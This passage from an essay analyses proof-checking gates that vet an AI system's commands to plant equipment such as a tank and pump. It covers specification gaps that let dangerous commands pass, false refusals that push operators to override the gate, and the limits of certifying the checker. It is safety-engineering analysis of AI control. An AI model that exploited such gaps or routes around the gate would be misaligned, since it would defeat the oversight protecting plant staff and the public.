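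An obvious accident would probably make people stop the machine, which limits the damage from a gap in the specification too. But technicians who test the checker will find that it works correctly, and the gap will remain until somebody identifies the missing condition. If the damage builds up slowly, as in the pipe, the AI may repeat the command thousands of times before anyone notices. A second checker with the same specification would accept the same commands.

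Hardware failures are easier to find. Designers could have the gate check a known dangerous command every hour, with the gate's output disconnected from the valve, and raise an alarm if the command passed. This would detect a gate stuck in the "accept" state within an hour instead of a year. The test would not reveal a gap that the people choosing the test commands hadn't thought of.

### Wrong refusals and the motive to bypass

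The gate can also refuse safe commands. Suppose an AI system sends 1,000 safe commands a day and the gate refuses 1 per cent of them. If each of those ten refusals stops work for 15 minutes, the plant loses two and a half hours of production a day.

Staff would soon learn to distrust the gate. If the AI sends one dangerous command a year, they see 3,650 wrong refusals for each correct one. Someone who overrides every refusal is right 99.97 per cent of the time, but the one wrong override may cause the accident that the gate was meant to prevent.

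Wrong refusals are hard to avoid because the method is deliberately cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for world models that, where feasible, include more possible effects than will occur. The tank's model assumes an inflow of 0.05 cubic metres per second. If the pump usually delivers 0.04, a 70-second fill would normally leave no more than 8.66 cubic metres in the tank, but the gate still refuses it. A gate also has to refuse a safe command if the AI can't find the proof in time, and checking long railway proofs took minutes or hours.

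These refusals arise in situations similar to those in which people defeat machine guards, especially troubleshooting, when workers need the machine to do something unusual. A world model is least likely to cover unusual commands, so a gate may refuse most often when operators most want to intervene.

Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that people are tempted to disregard costly safety measures. They expect some forms of their approach to reduce this temptation, because developers could reuse specifications and verification tools to check each new AI system more cheaply. But the operator would still face ten stops a day.

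To limit wrong refusals to one a month, the gate could refuse only about one safe command in 30,000. More accurate measurements would reduce refusals more safely than loosening the specification, which might let dangerous commands through. The gate could also report which condition failed, so that the AI could propose a smaller action. In the tank example, the AI could request 62 seconds, which the existing model would barely permit, instead of 70.

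### What a certificate for the checker could cover

A proof checker should be easier to certify than most safety software, because it is small and has an exactly defined task. The Metamath checker Omohundro gives as an example has 708 lines of Python, which is longer than the 300-line checker but still short enough for an assessor to read in full. But a Python program relies on an interpreter, an operating system and a processor, which are all much harder to assess. A manufacturer would probably have to rewrite the checker for a safety controller.

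| Claim | Evidence | Could a product certificate cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The checker accepts only valid proofs | Code review, or a formal proof about the checker | Yes |
| Hardware faults lead to refusal | Failure analysis and fault-injection tests | Yes, up to a stated failure rate |
| The checker answers in time | Timing analysis and a limit on proof length | Yes |
| The specification covers the hazards | A hazard analysis of the particular plant | No |
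| The world model matches the plant | Measurements, repeated after every change | No |
| A refusal leaves the equipment safe | Analysis and tests of the backup | No |
| No command can go around the gate | Inspection of wiring, networks and overrides | No |

In an earlier talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2023) explained that he meant "provable" in the sense that the laws of physics rule out the harm, not in the weaker sense of persuading a judge. The last four claims in the table still require persuasion. An engineer has to convince an assessor that the pump delivers no more than the model says and that the drawings show every pipe into the tank. Dalrymple and colleagues rightly point out that regulators and outsiders can challenge assumptions that are written down, which is hard to do with the inside of a neural network.

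The assessor's approval also applies only to the plant as it was on the day of inspection. If staff later fit the larger pump, the tank can overflow even though the checker still accepts only valid proofs and its certificate is therefore still accurate.
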